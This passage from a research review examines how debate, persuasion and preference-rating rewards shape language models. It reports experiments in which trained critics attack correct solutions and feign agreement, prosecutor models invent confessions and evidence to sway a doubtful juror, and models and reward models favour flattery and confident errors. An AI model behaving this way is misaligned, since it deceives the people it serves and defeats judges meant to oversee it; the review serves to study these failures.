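Wells and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a different model. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on the harder questions in a standard set of competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker Meta model, judged the debates. One player proposed a solution and the other criticised it. In the longer format, the proposer then replied and the critic had the last word.

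The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh and emotive terms, calling correct solutions incomplete or inadequate. In the longer format, it also learned a tactic that the researchers call "back-stab". It would first say that the proposal appeared correct, then declare it wrong in a final statement that the proposer could not answer. Anyone counting concessions would have mistaken the first critique for an honest admission unless they read the debate to its end.

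The weak judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps of the longer format, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly and less severely when the Qwen model itself was the judge.

The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. Training compares solutions with one another, so a judge that is usually wrong can still favour correct ones. Suppose harsh critiques lead the judge to accept only 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, the judge gives the right verdict only about 36 per cent of the time. But correct solutions receive five times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so the proposer learns to produce correct solutions.

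With the weak judge, the debate-trained model's accuracy fell between those of a model trained to convince the judge without a critic and a model trained on true answers. With the stronger judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. These results come from one run of each set-up on one dataset. The researchers also say they were to some extent aiming for a positive result and put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

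Kenton and colleagues think the judge stayed reliable at Google DeepMind but not in the Qwen experiment partly because the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training, which led the other team to weaken it by cutting short its reasoning. Wells and colleagues attribute their result to the rules of their game, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. But both rules also applied in the basic Google DeepMind format, where Bob's critique came last. A more likely difference is the length of the critiques. Google DeepMind capped them at 150 words or fewer, while the Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (pieces of words) each time it spoke. Bob also overwhelmed his judge before the cap was introduced. The two critics may therefore be much the same apart from how much they could write, though nobody has run the comparison that would settle this.

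### Debaters who argue for an assigned side

Arnesen and colleagues published a more encouraging result in 2024, using a different debate setup. Their questions were about short stories, and the judge could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. The debaters were copies of a small Llama 3 model, which first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. The team mixed in one ordinary instruction-following example for every two debate examples to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. These examples may also have helped preserve the way the model normally chats, so the study is a weak test of whether debate training alone would change that.

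The model then debated copies of itself. Each training pair contained two speeches defending the same answer, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that answer. After the model's debate training, the judge answered questions 4 percentage points more accurately. The judge had not been trained further, so the gain must have come from the speeches. The team concluded from its comparisons that debate training encouraged stronger and more informative arguments, with more quoted evidence.

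In consultancy, by contrast, greater skill at convincing the judge did not make the judge more accurate. The team had already trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts to make it harder to fool. Before that training, it sided with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. In another test, the judge read a one-sided case for each answer before deciding. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, so much of debate's advantage seems to come from hearing both sides rather than from rebuttal. Even in this test, more skilled consultants did not make the judge more accurate.

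The Llama debaters may have learned better habits than Bob because their judge lacked evidence about the story, which they could supply by quoting it. Bob's mathematics judge already had the whole solution, so Bob could influence the judge only by commenting. But debaters who quote more don't necessarily quote fairly. In a sample debate about why a family is travelling through space, each debater dismisses the other's argument as "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. The debater arguing that the family wants money cites a grandfather's complaint about an unreliable vehicle and presents it as disappointment with an investment.

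Assigning sides guarantees that the debaters defend different answers. When Wells and colleagues instead let each debater propose an answer, the two often gave essentially the same solution and then agreed, if the rules let them, or argued about superficial details. But assigning sides also means that one debater has to defend the wrong answer in every debate. Wells and colleagues note that this breaks the 2018 proposal's principle that nobody should be forced to lie.

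It also limits what the training can teach. Both speeches in each pair defended the same answer, so the model learned how to argue for a position but not which position to take. A debater that says "you are right" after a good reply would make the judge less confident in its side, so training would discourage such concessions. Bob's instructions let him agree with Alice, but his reward tied him to an assigned side just as firmly.

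Bob's situation is arguably worse preparation for an assistant. A model told to act as an advocate may learn to advocate only when given that instruction. Bob learned to attack correct solutions under an instruction that he had a duty to be honest, and a developer might use very similar words in an assistant's system prompt. But Bob's prompt also described a debate with an opponent and a judge, and the model may have learned to respond to that part.

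### Rules that forbid conceding

Some experiments forbid debaters from conceding. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both debaters on 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. The sentence "You are forbidden from conceding" appears in the critic's instructions for the programming problems and in the proposer's instructions for replying, so any stubbornness in the transcripts comes from the prompt.

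The team trained no weights. Instead it generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and used a weaker model's scores to choose among them. In *best-of-n* selection, one draws n samples and keeps the one that scores highest. If the 50 samples rank from 1 (lowest) to 50 (highest), the probability of selecting the sample with rank k is

(k/50)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/50)ⁿ.

At n = 1, every sample has a 2 per cent chance of being selected. At n = 10, the top one has about an 18 per cent chance. Raising n roughly reproduces the effect of more training using less computation, and the researchers can raise it separately for the proposer and the critic.

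On the programming problems, solutions selected for the judge's approval alone won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference, on average, to the accuracy of the solutions. A reply from the proposer helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs.

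This conflicts with the Google DeepMind results. Kenton and colleagues report that a fixed critic did no better than no critic in early experiments, and they conclude that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Both findings could be right, because selecting from 50 samples applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run, and a fixed critic may be adequate only until the proposer learns to get past it. Gould and colleagues suggest something similar.

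Whether a fixed critic is enough matters a good deal for everyday assistants. If it is, developers can get the benefit of debate without rewarding any model for attacking correct answers. If the critic has to train too, they could give it separate weights and never release it. Separate weights would double the memory needed, and Google DeepMind used one set for both players.

A critique from the programming problems shows that a critic can be right despite faulty reasoning. A proposed program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a branching path. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting in the middle. The formula gives 6, but the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula broken. Gould and colleagues count this as a successful counterexample, and the formula does fail here. But the correct answer is 5, because the first step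 always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. After reading the critique, the judge gave the program no chance of being correct. That verdict was right, but it relied partly on a wrong calculation, which a reward based on the verdict would also have reinforced.

Reedi and colleagues (2025) evolved the debaters' prompts and also left the models' weights unchanged. A prompt stops affecting a model once it is removed, so such work can identify instructions that win debates but cannot show how training a model to win would change it.

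### Better verdicts and worse conduct

Debate training can affect the judge's verdicts, the accuracy of the proposed answers and how the debaters behave. The experiments do not show the three improving or worsening together.

| Experiment | What it optimised | What set the critic's side | Verdicts and answers | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Model weights | The reward | Judge stayed reliable for longer; answers slightly better | Critic rarely conceded and quibbled over wording |
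| Wells and colleagues | Model weights | The reward | Judge rejected more correct answers; answers still improved | Critic made spurious attacks and feigned agreement |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Model weights | Assignment of an answer | Judge 4 points more accurate | More informative speeches |
| Gould and colleagues | Choice among samples | The prompt, which forbade conceding | Adding a critic usually helped; optimising it barely did | Set by the prompt |

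A judge can benefit from a critic who behaves badly, as long as the judge checks what the critic says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined this in debates between models, without training the models. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and tasks, by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, and gave no benefit in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's view as a claim to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

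The Google DeepMind judge was warned in its instructions that Bob would look for flaws even in correct solutions. This contradicted Bob's own instructions to be an honest broker, but it described his behavior after training well. With that warning and room to reason, the judge could accept a critique that identified a real error and dismiss one that raised an empty objection. Bob's habit of objecting to everything then did little harm to the verdict, and it was useful when the solution was wrong.

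A developer who looks only at the judge's accuracy could call the training a success and miss what happened to the critic. One who looks only at the critic could call it a failure, even though the Qwen model's solutions improved despite the spurious attacks on them. The handicapped judge, which could not reason before it voted, accepted Bob's invented quotations. A person who relies on the critic directly, without the time or knowledge to check its objections, might also accept false ones.

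## Rewarding changes in the listener's belief

When a model is rewarded for persuading a listener, the listener has to notice false claims without help, whereas the judge in a debate can rely on an opponent to point them out.

The reward depends only on how far the listener's belief moves toward the speaker's position. A prosecutor who takes a juror from 10 to 90 per cent sure of guilt receives a reward of 0.8 whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and whether the change came from a real witness, an invented witness or a threat. The prosecutor loses reward for giving the juror a good reason to doubt the defendant's guilt.

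This setup is closer to a chat than debate is, because the woman with the damp wall also has to judge the assistant's case without a second model to point out its mistakes. The main difference is that researchers usually assign the position the model must argue for, whereas an assistant normally reaches its own answer.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues used 1,221 cases tried between 1674 and 1913, with 1,121 for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor was either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, both small Alibaba models, and was trained for 100 steps. A larger Qwen model played the juror. A neutral juror's belief started at 0.5. A stubborn juror's belief started at 0.1, and that juror was told to require overwhelming evidence and discount mere rhetoric.

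The set-up made lying easy. The juror never saw the list of evidence, and no defence lawyer spoke. The juror was also told that the prosecutor might hold some evidence back, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was true. The prosecutor's instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

Training made both models far more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average change in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. This juror starts at 0.1 and can move by at most 0.9, so a change of 0.86 left it about 96 per cent sure of guilt on average.

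That figure is suspicious even before reading a transcript. If listeners' starting beliefs are right on average, and the listeners allow properly for a speaker's motives, evidence for and against should balance out over many cases and leave their average belief unchanged. A juror whose belief rises from 10 to 96 per cent in case after case either started much too low or believed things it should not have.

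Before training, the prosecutor made about one fabricated claim per game against the stubborn juror, and afterwards it made more than six. A model counted these claims by comparing each argument with the evidence list. It counted only specific, checkable facts missing from the list, such as a named person, a document or a date, and ignored unfair inferences, such as saying that an innocent man would not have run away.

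Wei and colleagues also looked for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they classed as misaligned. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25 per cent. The largest increases were in fabrication, misrepresentation of real evidence and what they call belief coercion, or telling the juror what probability or verdict to reach. "Coercion" seems a strong word for phrases like "I urge you to update your belief", since human prosecutors routinely ask juries to convict. They also classed time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear as acceptable. The count of fabrications is therefore better evidence than the count of strategies.

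Doctoral students reviewed the model's verdicts on 30 games for the researchers and agreed with 95 per cent of them. However, the students were reviewing verdicts the model had already given, and none of the 30 games involved a prosecutor trained on belief change alone.

### How a doubtful juror invited a false confession

In one of the published cases, a sailor named Charles Henley accused George Ackerman and David Gutteridge of stealing his bag of clothes after they invited him home for supper. The evidence against them was reasonably good. A constable had found the clothes under a bed in a locked back room, and both men had denied seeing the bag. After the first round, the stubborn juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45. Its stated reasons were that nobody had seen the theft and nobody had confessed.

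In the second round, the trained 4B model cited a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from the public house, although the trial took place before the First World War. Neither item was in the evidence. The model then told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90 per cent.

In its written reasoning, the model acting as prosecutor noted that the juror was sceptical because there was no eyewitness or direct admission. It then set about inventing an admission to meet that objection. An honest persuader would also want to know what might change the juror's mind, but would then have to check whether such evidence existed.

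Across the test cases, the prosecutor behaved worse after training against a stubborn juror. The 4B model fabricated something in nearly all of its games, compared with 73 per cent after training against a neutral juror. This may be because the stubborn juror's belief could rise by 0.9 instead of 0.5, which made a larger reward possible. It may also be because the stubborn juror discounted circumstantial evidence, which was often the best the prosecutor had. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

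This is probably the experiment's most worrying result for everyday disagreement. A user who asks for better evidence before giving up a belief is behaving sensibly, as was the juror who wanted an eyewitness or a confession. This reward gives a model the strongest incentive to mislead that kind of user.

### Honest arguments also earned reward

Wei and colleagues wanted to know which strategies went with larger changes in belief. A simple comparison would mislead, because some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments. They therefore collected 8,800 games and computed an adjusted correlation for each strategy:

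r = Corr(x − α_x − β_x, y − α_y − β_y).

Here y is the juror's final belief, and x is 1 if the strategy appears in the game and 0 if it does not. The α terms remove the average effect of the model and prompt, and the β terms remove the average effect of the case. If games about one theft usually end with the juror's belief at 0.60, and a game with an invented witness ends at 0.75, only the extra 0.15 is used to estimate how inventing evidence affects the juror's belief.

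Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication had some of the strongest positive correlations. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the listener) also had positive correlations. The reward favoured any method that changed the juror's belief, which sometimes included honest ones.

These correlations do not prove that fabrication caused the larger shifts, because a model might fabricate more freely in games it is already winning. In a forgery case, the 8B model had brought the juror's belief to 0.92 by the last round, leaving at most 0.08 to gain, but it still invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a confession under oath.

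### Whether the models recognised their own inventions

A prosecutor model may fabricate evidence knowingly, or because it has lost track of what the evidence list contains. To find out which, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each claim was true. Sometimes they asked in a fresh prompt with the evidence attached. Other times, they replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with the question and require a truthful answer.

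The models made more mistakes when they were asked the question in the middle of the trial. This resembles how the human debaters came to believe the side they had to argue, and it suggests that the role or the preceding argument affected the models' answers. As training went on, the models, including the prosecutor, also got worse at spotting a given set of fabrications, even though the prosecutor's later fabrications were easier to spot.

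Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination rather than deliberate deception, meaning that the model mistook its invention for real evidence. That seems plausible, but every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would have shown the same decline.

Teaching the models to recognise fabrications did not stop them from fabricating. The team added training examples in which the models had to judge whether a piece of evidence was real. Their accuracy on invented claims became nearly perfect, but they used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. A model that can identify a bad argument may therefore still make one.

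### What guidance and penalties achieved

After training, both models also fabricated substantially more in two persuasion tasks that they had not been trained on, and the 8B model's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house. In the other, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt healthier habits. The nutrition task is a little like an ordinary request for advice, but the model was still prompted to persuade, and the task had only 28 scenarios.

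The team tried several remedies in the trials. Giving the prosecutor definitions of every permitted and forbidden strategy reduced misaligned strategies before reinforcement learning by 6.2 per cent in the 4B model and 13.8 per cent in the 8B model. Adding examples of clean arguments helped more, and with examples from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1 per cent in the 4B model and 16.4 per cent in the 8B model. But once training that rewarded belief change began, the prosecutors quickly went back to misaligned strategies.

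In one transcript, the model lists the rules in its reasoning and promises to make no false claims. It then presents an invented letter dated 1 November 1849, which it says was written a week before an assault that took place on 3 November.

Changing the reward worked better. The team subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditing model found:

reward = belief change + format bonus − 0.3 × (number of kinds used).

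After 200 steps, this reduced misaligned strategies by 56.7 per cent in the 4B model and 55.3 per cent in the 8B model. With examples from GPT-5.4-mini added, the reductions were 72.1 and 60.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from less coercion, while distortion was harder to remove.

The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. With the penalty but without the clean examples, the change in belief grew by only 27.3 per cent in the 4B model and 26.0 per cent in the 8B model. Training on belief change alone had raised it by about 76 and 132 per cent, though from a slightly different starting prompt. Some of the lost persuasiveness had depended on invented confessions, so the listener is no worse off without it.

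In the sailor's case, a 4B model trained with both the penalty and the clean examples no longer invented a note. It brought the juror's belief to 0.82 by the second round with arguments from the listed evidence. But in the two published rounds, it never mentioned that Ackerman's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. Leaving out inconvenient evidence is not among the 42 strategies, so the penalty did not discourage it. For someone who wants information, this omission could matter as much as invented evidence.

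### Political conversations with real people

A model juror may be a poor substitute for a person, especially when the juror is instructed to trust the evidence. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

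To make the models more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chat model generated at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the largest predicted change, much as Gould and colleagues selected critiques. The chat model's weights did not change, so the experiment shows which replies this reward favours but not what habits a model would learn from being trained on it.

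Hackenburg and colleagues report that persuasion training of this kind increased the effect by as much as 51 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, selecting replies raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9. Averaged over the open models, it added 2.3 points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The gain was only about 0.6 points for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

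Other ways of increasing persuasion brought larger losses in accuracy. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI has not published the details of how their training differed, so a persuasion reward is only one possible cause.

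The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The averages across the study were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the combined system, compared with about one for the study average.

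This looks very much like the result from the Old Bailey, but here the false claims may have been a by-product of producing so many facts so quickly. When the team told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of false claims rose slightly, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more claims persuaded people more, but for a given number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive.

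In one comparison, training the open models to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 percentage points more accurate but did not make the models noticeably more persuasive. This suggests that accuracy need not fall, but it does not show how to improve both accuracy and persuasiveness.

### Sales pitches, campaign statements and news posts

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to win over audiences with a single message. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, 20 simulated readers with different personalities compared two messages, and training reinforced the one most of them preferred. A second method also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

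The reward here comes from a choice between two messages, not a measured change in belief, and the audience cannot reply. The experiment is still useful because the messages are meant to persuade and the source material shows what the model should have said. The models had instructions to remain truthful.

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent increase in deceptive marketing. But the "sales" figure is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained model exceeded 50 per cent, and the two numbers come from different training methods. The table gives both measures for the same method, the one that included readers' comments. Its last two columns show the percentage of messages that contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

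| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In most rows, the model won more often and also misled more often, but the increases varied widely. Llama's deceptive marketing rose 14 per cent, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. Qwen's disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49. One trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article's figure was at least 78. But Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading.

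El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. This confirms that training on simulated readers can produce messages that appeal to real ones. The sales results are weak evidence of whether this training makes messages much less honest, and the social media results on that question vary by model.

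### Persuading with more information

Cheng and You (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They based their experiment on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a speaker can influence a rational listener just by choosing what information to provide.

Suppose 10 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Without further evidence, the judge convicts nobody. A prosecutor then commits to a test that flags every guilty defendant and one in nine innocent ones. The test flags 10 guilty and 10 innocent people, so each has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 20. The prosecutor reported every result truthfully, and the judge understood the test perfectly. The test changed the judge's decisions even though the average probability of guilt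 the judge assigns across the 100 defendants is still 10 per cent.

A speaker who cares only about the verdict can still, in principle, persuade honestly. Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to argue for claims taken mostly from online debates. A larger Llama model rated its support for each claim on a seven-point scale, and the reward was the increase in that rating. In three-round conversations, training raised the average increase from 0.21 to 0.38 points. The trained model also became more persuasive to two other listener models, so it had not just learned one listener's quirks. Cheng and You write that training made the messages more informative and better calibrated.

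They did not report whether the information was true. Their classification of persuasion strategies has a category for concrete facts or evidence, which could easily include invented statistics. The listener's instructions also said that the speaker was trying to influence it but would still use information objectively, which is close to the assurance that made the Old Bailey juror so easy to deceive.

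A sample conversation with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that the team did not train, shows why this matters. The listener asks for specific data on how courts punish emotional and physical harm. DeepSeek-R1 replies with precise percentages and a study attributed to the University of Washington, and the listener then agrees more strongly. Some or all of these figures may be real, but nothing in the experiment depended on whether they were.

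Cheng and You's result does not really conflict with the others. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasive models provided more information, and when they checked it, more of it was wrong. Cheng and You showed that a persuasion reward can produce arguments that look more informative, but whether those arguments were honest remains open.

### When a false claim pays

A simple calculation helps to explain when a persuasion reward is likely to teach deception. Suppose a false claim raises the listener's final belief by g if the listener accepts it and lowers it by l if the listener catches it. Let d be the probability of being caught, and λ any penalty in the reward. On average, the claim then changes the reward by

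(1 − d) × g − d × l − λ.

The listener's ability to check claims determines d. It was close to zero for the Old Bailey juror, because the juror could not see the evidence and had been told to trust it. The judge in the Google DeepMind debates could work through the algebra and reject a false objection. None of the four persuasion experiments varied how easily the listener could check a claim. Giving the juror the evidence list and retraining the prosecutor would test this directly and would not be difficult.

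A model has less to gain from inventing evidence when it has something true and convincing to offer. The debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues could quote a story that their judge had not read, and they learned to quote more. In the political conversations, the models may have run short of relevant facts they could recall accurately, particularly when trying to make 25 claims in nine minutes. A shortage of facts is not the only cause of invention, however. In the sailor's case, one prosecutor invented a confession even though another brought the same juror to 0.82 with the real evidence.

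The penalty of 0.3 deters lying least when the juror is most doubtful. If a juror is already at 0.80, a lie can add no more than 0.20, so a prosecutor who expects the auditor to catch it would lose by lying. If the juror is at 0.35, a convincing false confession could add as much as 0.65, which is more than the penalty. The penalty also applies only once per kind of misconduct, so a prosecutor who has fabricated one piece of evidence can fabricate five more without a further penalty.

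## Rewarding what raters prefer: confidence and agreement

The debaters and prosecutors were research models, but preference ratings already shape the assistants people use. People who worry that ratings teach assistants to argue may mean that raters favour confidence, agreement with their own views, or confident rebuttals. The evidence for these claims differs, and the preferences can conflict. If an assistant tells the woman with the damp wall that she is certainly wrong about her tumble dryer, sounding sure may raise its rating while contradicting her may lower it.

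### Errors that confidence hides

Crowdworkers overlook more mistakes in answers that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* by using hidden instructions to change the tone of models' answers. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. One group of workers marked factual errors and other faults, and a separate group rated each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked a sample of answers to estimate how many errors there really were.

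The workers undercounted factual errors, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They reported more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims.

Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which caused which, because a good answer may come across as assertive. The missed errors are the firmer result, and they matter for training because raters cannot penalise mistakes they don't notice. In another part of the study, even the factual errors that workers did notice lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

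Raters can disfavour doubt without favouring emphatic certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues counted expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", and of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", in the data behind an open reward model. Both were rarer in the texts that raters chose than in those they rejected (2.72 against 2.95 per cent for certainty, and 4.47 against 5.02 per cent for doubt). In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful texts 8 per cent less often than emphatic ones and 9 per cent less often than plain statements.

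Raters therefore seem to penalise doubt without rewarding extra certainty, perhaps because a plain statement already sounds certain. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a trivia game about capital cities. They showed 25 people only the opening words of an imaginary assistant's answer and had them choose whether to rely on it or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90 per cent of the time when it began with an expression of certainty, and about as often when it began with a plain "The answer is". When it began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90 per cent of the time.

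Some kinds of caution may not lower ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people during their own conversations in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, cautionary phrases made almost no difference to the rating. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI were associated with lower ratings, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale for a typical difference in how often they appeared. Length had the strongest association, at 5.6 points, which resembles the debate judge's preference for long critiques.

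These findings need not conflict with the penalty on doubt. An answer can advise caution without expressing doubt about the diagnosis, as in "Get a second opinion before you dig up the garden." The wording of the rated answers was also not experimentally controlled, so other differences between them could have hidden a small effect.

### Reward models and hedged answers

A reward model may exaggerate a mild preference in the ratings it learned from. Zhou and colleagues found that the open reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the standard formula for preference ratings, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain version wins more than 99 per cent of comparisons. The human bias in the training data was far smaller. But the researchers scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them,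 so the gap for complete answers could be much smaller.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of complete answers from a standard collection in which one answer is known to be better, then added a line to each giving its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, reward models consistently scored the copy with the high number above the other, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had a high number and the better one a low number, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the confidence lines.

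The bias persists in more recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five, including one that led a public ranking and the older one that Zhou and colleagues had tested. They used questions with known answers in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and hedged some answers with the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a sound reward model able to do the task should rank the possible answers in this order:

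r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct).

All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although a hedge should raise a wrong answer's score because it warns the reader. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it out fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A policy trained on such scores could earn less reward for a correct answer that admits some doubt than for a wrong answer that sounds sure.

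This is a fault in the score, though, and Fein and colleagues did not train any assistants on these reward models. Their test also covers only doubt stated up front about a question with a single answer. An assistant explaining a damp wall could express uncertainty in many less obvious ways.

A rater who sees one answer at a time also cannot take into account the harm that overconfidence does later. In another version of the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had the imaginary assistant give five confident wrong answers during the first 20 questions and hedge properly for the remaining 30. Players averaged 86 per cent on those 30. Another group instead saw five correct answers that were needlessly hedged, and averaged 98 per cent afterwards. The confident errors did more lasting damage to players' judgement of when to trust the assistant.

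### Agreement depends on who is rating

The clearest evidence that people like agreement comes from conversations about their own lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. At that rate, if people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

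An earlier version of the study, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), covered two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict with the model. Participants rated the sycophantic responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on those ratings would reward a model for telling people they were in the right.

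Raters seem to respond differently when the opinion in the question is someone else's. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues wrote 100 questions that expressed a view, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". They prepared two versions of each answer, one of which agreed with and praised the questioner more. Human judges chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as they would if they had no preference.

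A likely explanation is that the judges had no stake in the opinions. Someone paid to read a stranger's remark about modern art loses nothing when an answer disagrees with it, unlike a person who has just described a quarrel with their own sister. The tone of the agreement may also matter, because the rewritten answers were sometimes gushing. One sample calls a question about exercise "insightful" and is effusive about how perfectly exercise fits with good health, which some readers would find irritating whatever their opinion.

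Neither explanation helps much when a model does the judging. Bharadwaj and colleagues used three commercial models as evaluators, and these picked the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, although, like the human judges, they had no stake in modern art. The study's four reward models were closer to the human rate.

Factual questions give a sharper test because agreement can be plainly wrong. Fein and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that reward models often scored agreement with the user above a correct answer. To see whether newer models still did this, Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could otherwise get right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in about 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Most of the newer models did better than the oldest, though one still favoured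 the user's wrong answer 58 per cent of the time.

Agreement is also harder to remove from a reward model than the penalty on hedging. Fein and colleagues reduced the hedging bias by deleting a single direction from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading an answer. The same method could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with right ones. This makes sense because a user who suggests an answer is often correct, so a reward model that ignored suggestions would discard useful evidence.

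### When ratings could reward a rebuttal

Suppose a reward model, or the rater behind it, adds 0.5 to an answer's score for sounding confident and subtracts 0.8 for contradicting something the rater believes. These weights are invented to show how the two preferences combine. A hedged answer that agrees with the rater scores 0.

| Reply | Score from a rater who holds the belief | Score from a rater with no stake |
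|---|---|---|
| Confident agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hedged agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Confident rebuttal | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hedged rebuttal | −0.8 | 0 |

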